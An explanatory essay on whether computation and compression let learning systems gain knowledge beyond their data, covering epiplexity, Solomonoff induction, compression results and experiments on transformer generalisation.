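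The theorem assumes that secure generators exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. The generator also produces noise. A companion theorem bounds the epiplexity of its output by a constant plus nε, so the output contains almost nothing to learn. Theoretical results on creating learnable structure are much more limited. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a similar assumption, that some distributions over n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. They describe this as a very modest amount, far below the growth they estimate for natural data, and their proof doesn't identify any such distribution.

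They also show that a transformation cannot add much if a short, fast program undoes it. An observer can run that program first and then predict the original data, so the transformation can lengthen the two-part message by little more than the length of the program. They suggest using transformations that are hard to reverse to make interesting synthetic data.

### Three rules for a row of cells

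An experiment with elementary cellular automata provides evidence that computation can also create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell updates at each step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible update rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later, and estimated the information in the outputs for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

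They compared three rules, each of which fits on one line:

| Rule | New value of a cell | Result for the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Loss falls quickly to its minimum; little entropy, little epiplexity |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Loss does not fall; maximal entropy, no epiplexity |
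| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | Loss falls slowly; moderate entropy, high epiplexity |

Rule 15 is easy because each step shifts the pattern one place to the right and flips every cell, so after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the pattern has only moved 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the transformers learned nothing useful. Under rule 54, some patterns survive, travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can keep finding new regularities for as long as it trains.

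For an observer with unlimited time, the three cases are practically the same. The starting row determines the final row, so the conditional entropy is zero in each case, and the shortest programs for the three rules differ by a few bits at most. In the experiment, the same amount of computation can produce a trivial result, noise or something worth learning. More computation therefore does not guarantee knowledge, since rule 30 takes as much computation to run as rule 54.

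These results depend on the transformers having to produce the last row directly from the first. Finzi and colleagues also wrote a program for a single step of any such rule, in a restricted language that corresponds to what transformers can compute. A model that wrote out all 48 intermediate rows could therefore, in principle, apply rule 30 exactly. The rule's outputs look random only to a learner that lacks the time or space to do this.

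### The same chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the order of the data makes no difference. Learning x and then y gives the same total as learning y and then x:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

For an observer with limited computing time, the same data can be harder to predict in one order than in another. If a text gives two primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but the primes are hard to predict when the product comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-way permutations, which are reversible scramblings that are easy to compute but hard to undo. If such permutations exist, the time-bounded entropy is larger when the scrambled string comes first, and for long enough strings the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the string's length.

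They then tested whether a model learns more from data in a harder order. They took a large collection of online chess games and wrote each game both as the moves followed by the final position and as the final position followed by the moves. A model can get the final position by applying the moves in turn, but when the position comes first, it has to work out how a game might have reached it. They trained models with one million to 160 million parameters on about five billion tokens in each order.

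Putting the position first raised both the loss and the epiplexity. The gap disappeared at small computing budgets, probably because small models learned only surface patterns that both orders share. The researchers then trained a ten-million-parameter model from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with positions first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

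The model that predicted its training data less well transferred better, which is striking if you judge models by their loss. But the evidence is one tie and one win, at a single model size, and the format of the data could also explain the win. Each example in the judging task was a position followed by an answer, the same layout as in the position-first training data, while the puzzles came as lists of moves. The experiment does not show whether the winning model had learned more about chess or had only had more practice at reading a position first.

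### Does information get in through the choice of function?

This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which implies that no computation on an old corpus can reveal the result of a later coin toss. Computation helps answer questions when the data already determine the answer or at least provide evidence about it.

In a Substack post defending the inequality, Lydia Nottingham argues that its critics overlook the information in the choice of processing function. In a supposed counterexample by Pimentel and Cotterell, someone subtracts the true average θ from each number in a dataset, which makes the numbers more useful to a learner. But a learner who doesn't know θ could not have chosen that function. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message by brute force. Nottingham objects that nobody can pick the real message from the candidates without knowing something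 about its language. She adds that the functions inside trained networks come from enormous datasets, which the critics leave out of their equations.

This accounting is correct. Subtracting θ uses a fact about the source, so θ belongs on the data side of the inequality. Likewise, when someone decrypts an English message, their knowledge of English counts as background information. For a language model, the bound must cover the whole training corpus, not only the prompt.

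The objection has less force against the factoring example. The software that factored RSA-896 works on any number of that size and contained no information about its two prime factors. Nobody needed background knowledge to recognise the answer, because multiplication confirms it. Nottingham could still say that discovering the factoring method was the difficult part. But the method is general and already in the mathematical literature, so a model trained on that literature could use it on numbers that the literature never mentions. The model's users would then learn something that none of them knew, even though the total information, counted her way, stays within the limit.

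### Does epiplexity predict anything?

A measure of learned structure is useful for studying generalisation only if the structure helps beyond the training data. Finzi and colleagues do not guarantee that it will. A model can learn a great deal from a dataset without any of it helping on the next task, just as years of learning bus timetables would do little to improve someone's chess.

Later studies measured how often the structure helps. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, and tested all five on seven standard tasks without further training. The correlation between a text's epiplexity and its model's average score was 0.88. This is suggestive at best because it rests on only five data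 points, and two of the researchers also worked on the original paper.

They then used epiplexity to choose training data. During training, their program estimated which kinds of text would add the most epiplexity and sampled more of them. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on ten tasks was 43.3%, against 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% with no selection. For models a tenth of that size, the average was 39.5%, against 39.4% for the existing method. These gains are small but in the predicted direction.

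Su and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the dispute over conservation. They used one copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write training text for another, and rewarded the first copy whenever its text increased the estimated epiplexity of the data for the second. This stage added no new human text, yet after the usual fine-tuning the second copy averaged 76.7 on seven language tasks, compared with 73.9 for the original model.

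Most of that gain does not depend on epiplexity. A learner trained on text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 scored 76.0, and the methods of generating text differed by little compared with the variation between runs. One test of grammatical judgement accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.8 points, and the original model's scores on that test varied widely from run to run. The synthetic text also made the learners worse at predicting ordinary prose. The procedure gave almost no benefit when it started from random weights instead of GPT-2's. This fits a modest form of the computation view, in which any gain came from reworking what GPT-2 had already absorbed from human text.

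*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides a different test, using programs that generate artificial data for a language model to train on before it trains on real text. Across a range of these programs, models trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia articles better later on. The rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was −0.64. The final loss on the artificial data, which reflects how random the data look, had almost no relation to the later results. Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity.

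## The case that compression finds rules that reach past the data

A learner can learn a lot from a dataset with high epiplexity, and the compression view gives a reason to expect that what it learns will often apply elsewhere, though it may not. A learner that predicts its data well has in effect compressed the data, and the best way to compress a long, regular dataset is to find the rule behind it. That rule also covers cases the dataset does not contain.

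### Every predictor is a compressor

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. The toy model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). The coder gives each word a range between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, so "all" gets 0 to 0.44, "the" gets 0.44 to 0.77, "your" gets 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" gets 0.92 to 1. It then sends enough binary digits to specify an interval inside the right word's range. For "all", it can send 00, which specifies 0 to 0.25. For "that", it needs to send 1111, which specifies 0.9375 to 1. Encoding "all" therefore takes two bits and encoding "that" takes four, while the model's losses on those words are 1.18 and 3.64 bits.

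Most of this rounding disappears in longer texts. Suppose the next word is "the", which the model gives a probability of 0.9 after "all" and the coder lists first. The range for "all the" is then 0 to 0.396. The digits 00 still identify it, so the second word adds no digits. A receiver with a copy of the model can reverse each step. For a text of any length, the code is less than two bits longer than the model's total loss.

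Lowering a language model's loss is therefore the same task as making files smaller, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. A compressor can also be used as a predictor: if a continuation adds k bits to the compressed file, it is given a probability of 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip this way to continue half-finished images, with very noisy results.

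The receiver also needs the model, so a fair count of the bits includes the program, as it does for epiplexity. The first million square numbers fill about 12 megabytes as a list, but the program "print n × n for n from 1 to 1,000,000" is 37 characters long. If we change the last number to 2,000,000, the program prints another million squares that weren't in the list. A program that printed the same list but then switched to something else would need an extra instruction. For a list of only two or three squares, storing the numbers takes less space than stating the rule, so the argument applies only to data long enough for the rule to save space.

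### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for short programs into a complete theory of prediction. His predictor considers every program q that assigns probabilities to sequences, and gives it a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The predictor's own probability for a sequence x is the weighted sum

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

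As the sequence goes on, programs that predict the data badly lose weight, while those that predict equally well keep their relative weights. In the addition example, suppose the rule that discards all but the last ten digits takes 20 more bits to encode than ordinary addition. Both rules fit every sum in the data, so ordinary addition keeps 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the other rule.

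Now let μ be the true source of the sequence, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so S(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms gives

log₂ 1/S(x) ≤ log₂ 1/μ(x) + K(μ)

The predictor's total loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than the loss of someone who knew the source from the start, however long the sequence is. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) turns this into a limit on errors. Let S_t and μ_t be the probabilities that the predictor and the true source give to a 1 at step t. Then

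Σ E[(S_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the bound with this factor of one half. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) omits the factor because its sum counts the error once for each of the two possible next symbols.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the predictor's total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so we should expect the predictor to miss by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 steps. If the source is deterministic, every wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses in total.

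The proof does not assume that the data points are independent or come from a fixed distribution. The pattern in a sequence can change halfway through, as long as a single program generates the whole sequence. This makes the theorem much stronger than the usual statistical guarantees, which cover only new data from the training distribution.

But the theorem covers only continuations of the observed sequence, and it limits the number of errors without limiting when they occur. If a billion ten-digit sums come before the first eleven-digit one, the predictor may still get that one wrong. If no eleven-digit sum ever comes, the theorem doesn't constrain how the predictor would have answered one. Its confidence that ordinary addition applies to eleven-digit sums then comes entirely from the starting weights.

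Those weights depend on the universal machine, which is in effect the programming language we use to measure length. In a language with a built-in command for ten-digit addition, the digit-discarding rule could be shorter. If translating programs into another language takes 500 bits, the bound for our 1,000-bit source rises from 347 to 520. That increase hardly matters over billions of predictions, but the choice of language can decide the answer to a question the data don't settle.

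Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable. No procedure can run every program to the end, or work out in general which programs will ever finish.

### A similar bound for neural networks

*From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post written at the AI company Goodfire, tried to extend the theorem to neural networks by replacing program length with a volume of possible weights. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in a finite region, updates it by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of all the networks.

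Suppose one setting, w, predicts well, and a fraction 2^−1000 of the region consists of settings whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of w's on every possible input. After n predictions, the learner's total loss is then at most 1,000 + nε bits higher than w's. The proof resembles Solomonoff's in that it keeps only the matching settings in the average. The inputs need not come from a fixed distribution, so the bound still holds if a classifier of animal photographs moves from outdoor pictures to indoor ones.

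The bound requires a match "on every possible input", whereas the in-distribution theory that the post builds on requires only a close match on average over the training data, which many more settings achieve. The fraction of the region that qualifies is therefore smaller here, and the number of bits is higher. The post leaves open how much higher it is for real networks and how to estimate it. Like Solomonoff's, the bound limits total error, so a learner within it could still do badly just after a change in the data.

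The result also doesn't describe ordinary training, which ends with one setting of the weights rather than an average over all of them. The larger hope in the post is that networks, like Solomonoff induction, favour short programs. The post says this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because its definition of a network would include a family of polynomials. For transformers that write out intermediate steps, it reports that a proof was harder than expected.

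### Schmidhuber and Sutskever on compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applies the idea to the whole of science. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes physicists as looking for a program that compresses their observations better than the best one known, and he defines a discovery as an unusually large improvement in compression. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short program that greatly compresses records of falling apples and other objects. General relativity compresses the deviations that Newton's law left unexplained, although the AI researcher Tom Zahavy disputes that compression can account for its discovery.

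He also uses compression to define what is interesting. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because an observer cannot get better at compressing what it sees. The data from the dark room are already fully compressible, and the noise cannot be compressed at all. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding an artificial agent for every bit it saves by compressing its past observations better, so that it seeks out experiments with regularities still to find. Such an agent collects new data, so the conservation argument's limit for a fixed corpus does not apply.

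Schmidhuber's framework assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. His own example of gravity is a reason for some caution. If the observations had shown no measurable deviations from Newton's law, the extra code for relativity would have saved nothing, so the shortest program would have used Newton's law and been wrong about strong gravitational fields.

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain how language models learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises the talk. He first asked why training without labels should work. When a model learns from labelled examples, theorems guarantee that it will do well on new cases from the same distribution. But a language model trains on one task, predicting text, and people then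 use it for others.

Sutskever's answer, according to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, begins with a file X that holds the unlabelled data and a file Y that holds the task we care about. A good compressor should compress the two files together into no more space than they take separately, and any saving comes from structure they share. If the files take 100 and 20 megabytes separately but 110 together, the compressor has found ten megabytes of shared structure, and a better compressor would find more.

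Sutskever guarantees "low regret", meaning that nobody else could have got much more help from X. X may still not help, and it won't if it is random noise. The ideal compressor in this sense is the shortest program that outputs the data, because it can include a copy of any rival compressor and grow only by the length of that compressor's code. He then argues that training a neural network is a search through small programs, and that bigger networks come closer to the ideal.

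This is compatible with the data processing inequality. The shared structure is the Kolmogorov version of mutual information, so X can help with Y only if X contains something relevant to Y. This case differs from the popular conservation argument over how much counts as relevant. A file of correct sums and a file of much longer sums share the rule of addition, even though they have no sums in common.

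Sutskever's evidence came from iGPT, a transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of an image. The better it predicted pixels, the more useful its internal features were for classifying pictures. It fell slightly short of the best methods of the day on a large image benchmark. He chose images because he thought the behaviour of GPT models could be explained more simply, by the fact that a pattern repeated in a document will probably continue. He also admitted that his theory still relied heavily on informal argument.

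The step from shortest programs to trained networks needs the most support. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* cites a comment at the talk that the order of the data affects how a network trains but not Kolmogorov complexity. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, they are still far from the ideal compressor.

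### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained on websites, books and code. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small patches of greyscale photographs, recorded speech and random data, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the size of the models. The standard compressors could use the whole file rather than short pieces.

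| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC, although its training data contained almost none of either. (The paper's abstract gives better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for audio.) The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of the same files. So a model that compresses one kind of data well may not compress another well. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, its ability to pick up the regularities of a new sequence while reading it.

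This is generalisation to a very different distribution, but it is modest, because a model can save a lot of space on a photograph just by predicting that neighbouring pixels will be similar.

The result reverses if the model counts as part of the compressed file. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a gigabyte of photographs "compresses" to about 140 times its original size, which is far from the shortest description of them. Prequential coding is a fairer way to count for data that a model trains on. It adds up the losses during training and the length of the training code, and leaves out the weights because the receiver can repeat the training. By that measure, even very large networks can be efficient descriptions of their training data.

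Later work has supported the link between compression and ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress text from outside their training data. This is a correlation, and more data and computing power could improve both compression and scores. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), large language models are by far the most effective compressors of language today. The University of Cambridge's *A Tutorial on Algorithmic Information Theory in Modern ML* describes an attempt to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal by training them on the output of a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program.

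### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

CompressARC, introduced in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), is a more direct test of the compression view because it has almost no training data. It solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. CompressARC starts with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on the puzzle it is solving, without the answer for the new grid.

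The network turns random noise into a complete puzzle, including the missing grid. Training reduces the estimated number of bits needed to describe the noise and correct the network's mistakes on the visible grids. It doesn't directly constrain the missing grid, so the network fills that grid with whatever its compressed description of the visible ones produces. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics card, the network's two most frequent outputs for the missing grid become its two permitted guesses.

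CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image network that also trained only on the puzzle at hand solved 0.75% of the evaluation set.

In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre: red above, blue below, green to the right and yellow to the left. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the dividing lines into its answer. After 350, it coloured the side boxes correctly. Liao and Gu examined what the trained network stored about the puzzle and found the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. This is close to how a person would state the rule, and the network found it from a handful of examples.

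But the network started with built-in assumptions about the puzzles. Liao and Gu designed it to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the training puzzles to refine this design. CompressARC can crop a picture or join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. Liao and Gu believe its abilities come from particular layers they built for the purpose.

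It also leaves the network's weights out of the count, a choice the paper calls "somewhat reckless". At 16 bits each, the weights would take up about 1.2 million bits, while a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes about 3,000. The full program is therefore much longer than the puzzle it is supposed to compress. The experiment shows that a compression objective and a well-chosen architecture can find rules from very little data, but not that the shortest program was responsible.

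*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition based on the benchmark, lists CompressARC as the third-place paper. CompressARC scored about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize. Large language models have since come close to the maximum score on both sets of puzzles, but they were trained on far more data, which may include similar puzzles.

The programmer mvakde then tried the compression idea with an ordinary transformer. The model in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* trained from scratch on all the puzzles at once, with the evaluation answers hidden, and learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs. Partly inspired by Sutskever's talk, mvakde reasoned that compressing everything together would reveal more shared structure. The model solved 27.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

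The next version, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It no longer learned to predict the input grids, and its loss was worse but its score was better, which is hard to explain by compression. When it learned to predict the inputs again, it scored about 40%. Removing either the three-dimensional encoding of grid positions or the label linking examples of the same puzzle cut the score to 24%. The way the model represented the puzzles therefore mattered more than how much of them it compressed. Training on one puzzle at a time, as CompressARC does, gave 20%, so shared structure between puzzles did help.

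### Good compressions can disagree

The main objection to the compression view is that its strongest arguments are about the shortest description, while training finds only a good one. Two descriptions can be almost equally short and still imply different answers to new questions.

The two million sums show how small the difference in description length can be. The numbers to be added are random, so any description of the dataset needs tens of millions of bits to list them. Given those numbers, ordinary addition and the digit-discarding rule both produce every answer. If the second rule takes 20 extra bits, the two descriptions differ in length by less than one part in a million. A training method could therefore come within a thousandth of the best possible compression and still end up with either rule, even though the two rules disagree on almost every sum of eleven-digit numbers.

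Ordinary training does not count those 20 bits, because the loss does not depend on the length of the program. The network's inductive bias therefore determines which of the two rules it learns. The preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues found may help, but a pattern that is simple for a transformer may not have the shortest program.

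## The case that transformers only recombine what they have seen

The recombination view is a claim about that inductive bias. Its defenders think that a transformer trained by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, usually learns patterns tied to its examples rather than the rule behind them. If so, a transformer could fail on eleven-digit sums even though its data contain everything a better learner would need, whereas the conservation argument applies to every possible learner. The evidence has to come from experiments, and the answer may differ between architectures, datasets and training methods.

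### Gary Marcus and the even numbers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended a version of this view since the 1990s. In 1998 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Marcus described this early test to Hoffmann in the interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*.

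Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so a network trained only on them could get the last digit right by always answering 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights leading from the last input, which was always 0, never changed. A person would probably notice that every other digit is copied and expect the same of the last one. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus blames this kind of failure on the "localism" of neural network training.

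The even numbers fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0". Marcus argued that people reliably learn the useful rule, whereas networks do not. He concluded that networks interpolate well between examples but extrapolate poorly beyond them.

By late 2026, Marcus was defending a narrower position. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The communities around the proof checker Lean and its library have verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "genuinely amazing" but attributes it to months of expert human guidance, to Lean, and to a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He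 doubts that the method will work in fields without such tools. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he had written that OpenAI's new mathematical results could be a step towards general intelligence or could have no generality at all, and that the company had disclosed too little to tell.

This is consistent with his long-standing support for "neurosymbolic hybrids", which combine neural networks with rule-based software such as Lean. It is also very different from claiming that neural networks fail outside their training examples. The dispute is now largely about which part of a combined system is responsible for its success, and whether the system would work where nothing can check its answers.

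### François Chollet and games without instructions

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, makes almost the opposite complaint, that language models recombine too little. He thinks intelligence consists of recombining knowledge. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (Fast Company Middle East, March 2026), he said that models know more than any person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". He said they mostly retrieve patterns, whereas a person can assemble known patterns into a new model of an unfamiliar problem, an ability he calls fluid intelligence.

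In a January 2025 remark reposted by Simon Willison, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence", though it is little indication of how close a system is to a human. But later that year, the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) stated that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

Chollet's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how each level changes the rules. When it came out in March 2026, he said models struggled with these games because they had never played anything like them.

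Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the early failure to the test software, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, although Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it needed a special test setup.

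A system built on an open model shows more clearly how this can work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time, keep notes of which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out, and save scripts to reuse. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games, so everything it learned about a particular game was in its context and its files.

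Chollet had said in advance that a high score would mean less if a system had trained on millions of similar games, and outsiders cannot check whether closed models did. Still, "lost" no longer describes how these systems play. But they act and receive feedback, so the results don't show what a system can learn from a fixed corpus.

### Toby Ord on leaving the data's subspace

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more precise vocabulary. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, starts with data points x₁, x₂ and so on, and considers weighted sums of them:

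x = Σ αᵢ xᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1

Predicting the value at a new point is interpolation if some choice of weights between 0 and 1 produces the point. It is extrapolation if producing the point requires some weights below 0 or above 1. Ord calls it hyperpolation if no choice of weights produces the point. For example, if the known points are two towns on a map, a place directly between them requires interpolation, a place further along the same straight line requires extrapolation, and a place off the line requires hyperpolation.

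It may seem impossible to predict anything off the line, but Ord gives an example. Suppose we measure the height of a surface at many points along the line y = −20 and find that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The number 400 is unexplained, but it is the square of −20. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple centred on the origin. This formula has one fewer arbitrary constant than the original and predicts the height everywhere on the plane. This applies the compression view's reasoning to a surface. As Ord points out, infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the prediction depends on a preference for simplicity.

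Ord suggested in 2024 that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because they were poor at hyperpolation, citing their apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science. That evidence is now out of date. His framework is harder to apply to the proofs that have appeared since, because nobody knows how to place all existing mathematics in a space and check whether a new idea lies outside the region that mathematics occupies.

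Ord also noted an exception: models that turn a photograph into a short film. These models predict along a dimension, time, that the photograph does not have. They can do this because they trained on many films and so learned how still images generally continue. Ord says that these models learn to generalise, whereas most systems learn a generalisation. A language model that reads many worked examples of people extending an idea might learn something similar.

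Everyday use of "interpolation" is much looser than Ord's definition. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that, in high dimensions, a new data point almost never lies inside the region that earlier points enclose. Suppose we have 1,000 images, each with 10,000 independent pixel values. A new image can lie inside the region only if each of its pixels falls between the lowest and highest values seen for that pixel. The chance of this is 999/1001 for one pixel, but only about two in a billion for all 10,000. Real pixels are not independent, but the paper finds the same pattern in standard image datasets.

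Under the strict definition, an ordinary image classifier extrapolates nearly every time it works, so critics of transformers must mean something else by interpolation. Gray defines it as prediction from similarity to observed examples, which is closer to what Marcus means and can be tested.

### Experiments in which transformers stay close to their data

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), an early test that critics widely cited, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues trained small transformers on the inputs and outputs of functions from several families, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given a few points from a new function in one of these families, a model could identify the family and predict further points almost as well as the best possible method. It did badly on functions outside those families, including mixtures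 of a linear function and a sine wave. But the models had seen only a few families, and nothing in their training suggested that functions from different families could be mixed.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Their tasks combine two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

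Models trained from scratch on three of the four ways to chain two operations were 100% accurate on new strings with those chains. On the fourth chain, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they were 0.01% accurate. The few successes were coincidences on strings like ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. The two operations give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

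On the missing chain, the models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave the wrong answer. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations had to apply the other. They used the familiar order instead, so every chain of steps was wrong, but every answer was right because the order doesn't affect the result.

Changing the length of the strings hurt accuracy just as much. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter strings right, often adding or dropping letters, which produced four-letter answers. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question also reduced accuracy. Results were similar for models with up to three billion parameters and for two existing language models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on these tasks.

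They also prove a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on a new distribution:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + (a term for sampling error)

Here R is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be lower. When the two distributions do not overlap, Δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that the average loss is below about 2B, which is true of any model.

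The experiments are more informative than the theorem, but their training sets were extremely narrow. If every string has four letters, the rule "always write four letters" fits the data perfectly. Adding a tiny amount of the missing kind of data, around 0.015% in one test, let the models learn a new chain quickly. The failure is real, but it may be due as much to training on only three examples of composition as to the limits of transformers.

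Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, used a richer training set. The model receives two repeating sequences of digits and must add them digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The training data covered sequences that repeat every 4 to 14 digits, except for pairs in which both sequences repeat every 8 to 11 digits.

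The transformer reached 94.7% accuracy on familiar combinations, 29.8% on the missing ones and 22.6% when at least one length was outside the training range. Narrowing the gap in the data raised accuracy on the missing combinations to 56.5% but made almost no difference outside the range. Using seven layers instead of three raised accuracy to 57.2% on the missing combinations and 32.7% outside the range.

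Liu and colleagues conclude that more data and bigger models do not lead transformers to learn the rule. This goes beyond their results, since the biggest model they tested was small and still improving. They also argue mathematically that transformers cannot represent such rules, but the argument covers only one common method of encoding positions. They acknowledge that it leaves out attention and the other parts of the network.

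### Rare programs and unseen programs

Such tests should distinguish new cases that lie outside the support of the training distribution from those that are merely uncommon in training. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) examined the two separately in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They listed about seven million short arithmetic programs that combine up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root. A transformer received 1,000 inputs and outputs from a hidden program and had to write a program that matched them all.

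In the first experiment, all the distributions had the same support but weighted the programs differently. One favoured variety in how programs behave, another in how they are written, and a third balanced both. The table shows the percentage of hidden programs that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Variety in the training data | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on varied structure | Tested on both |
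|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Structure | 13.2 | 18.4 | 15.5 |
| Both | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

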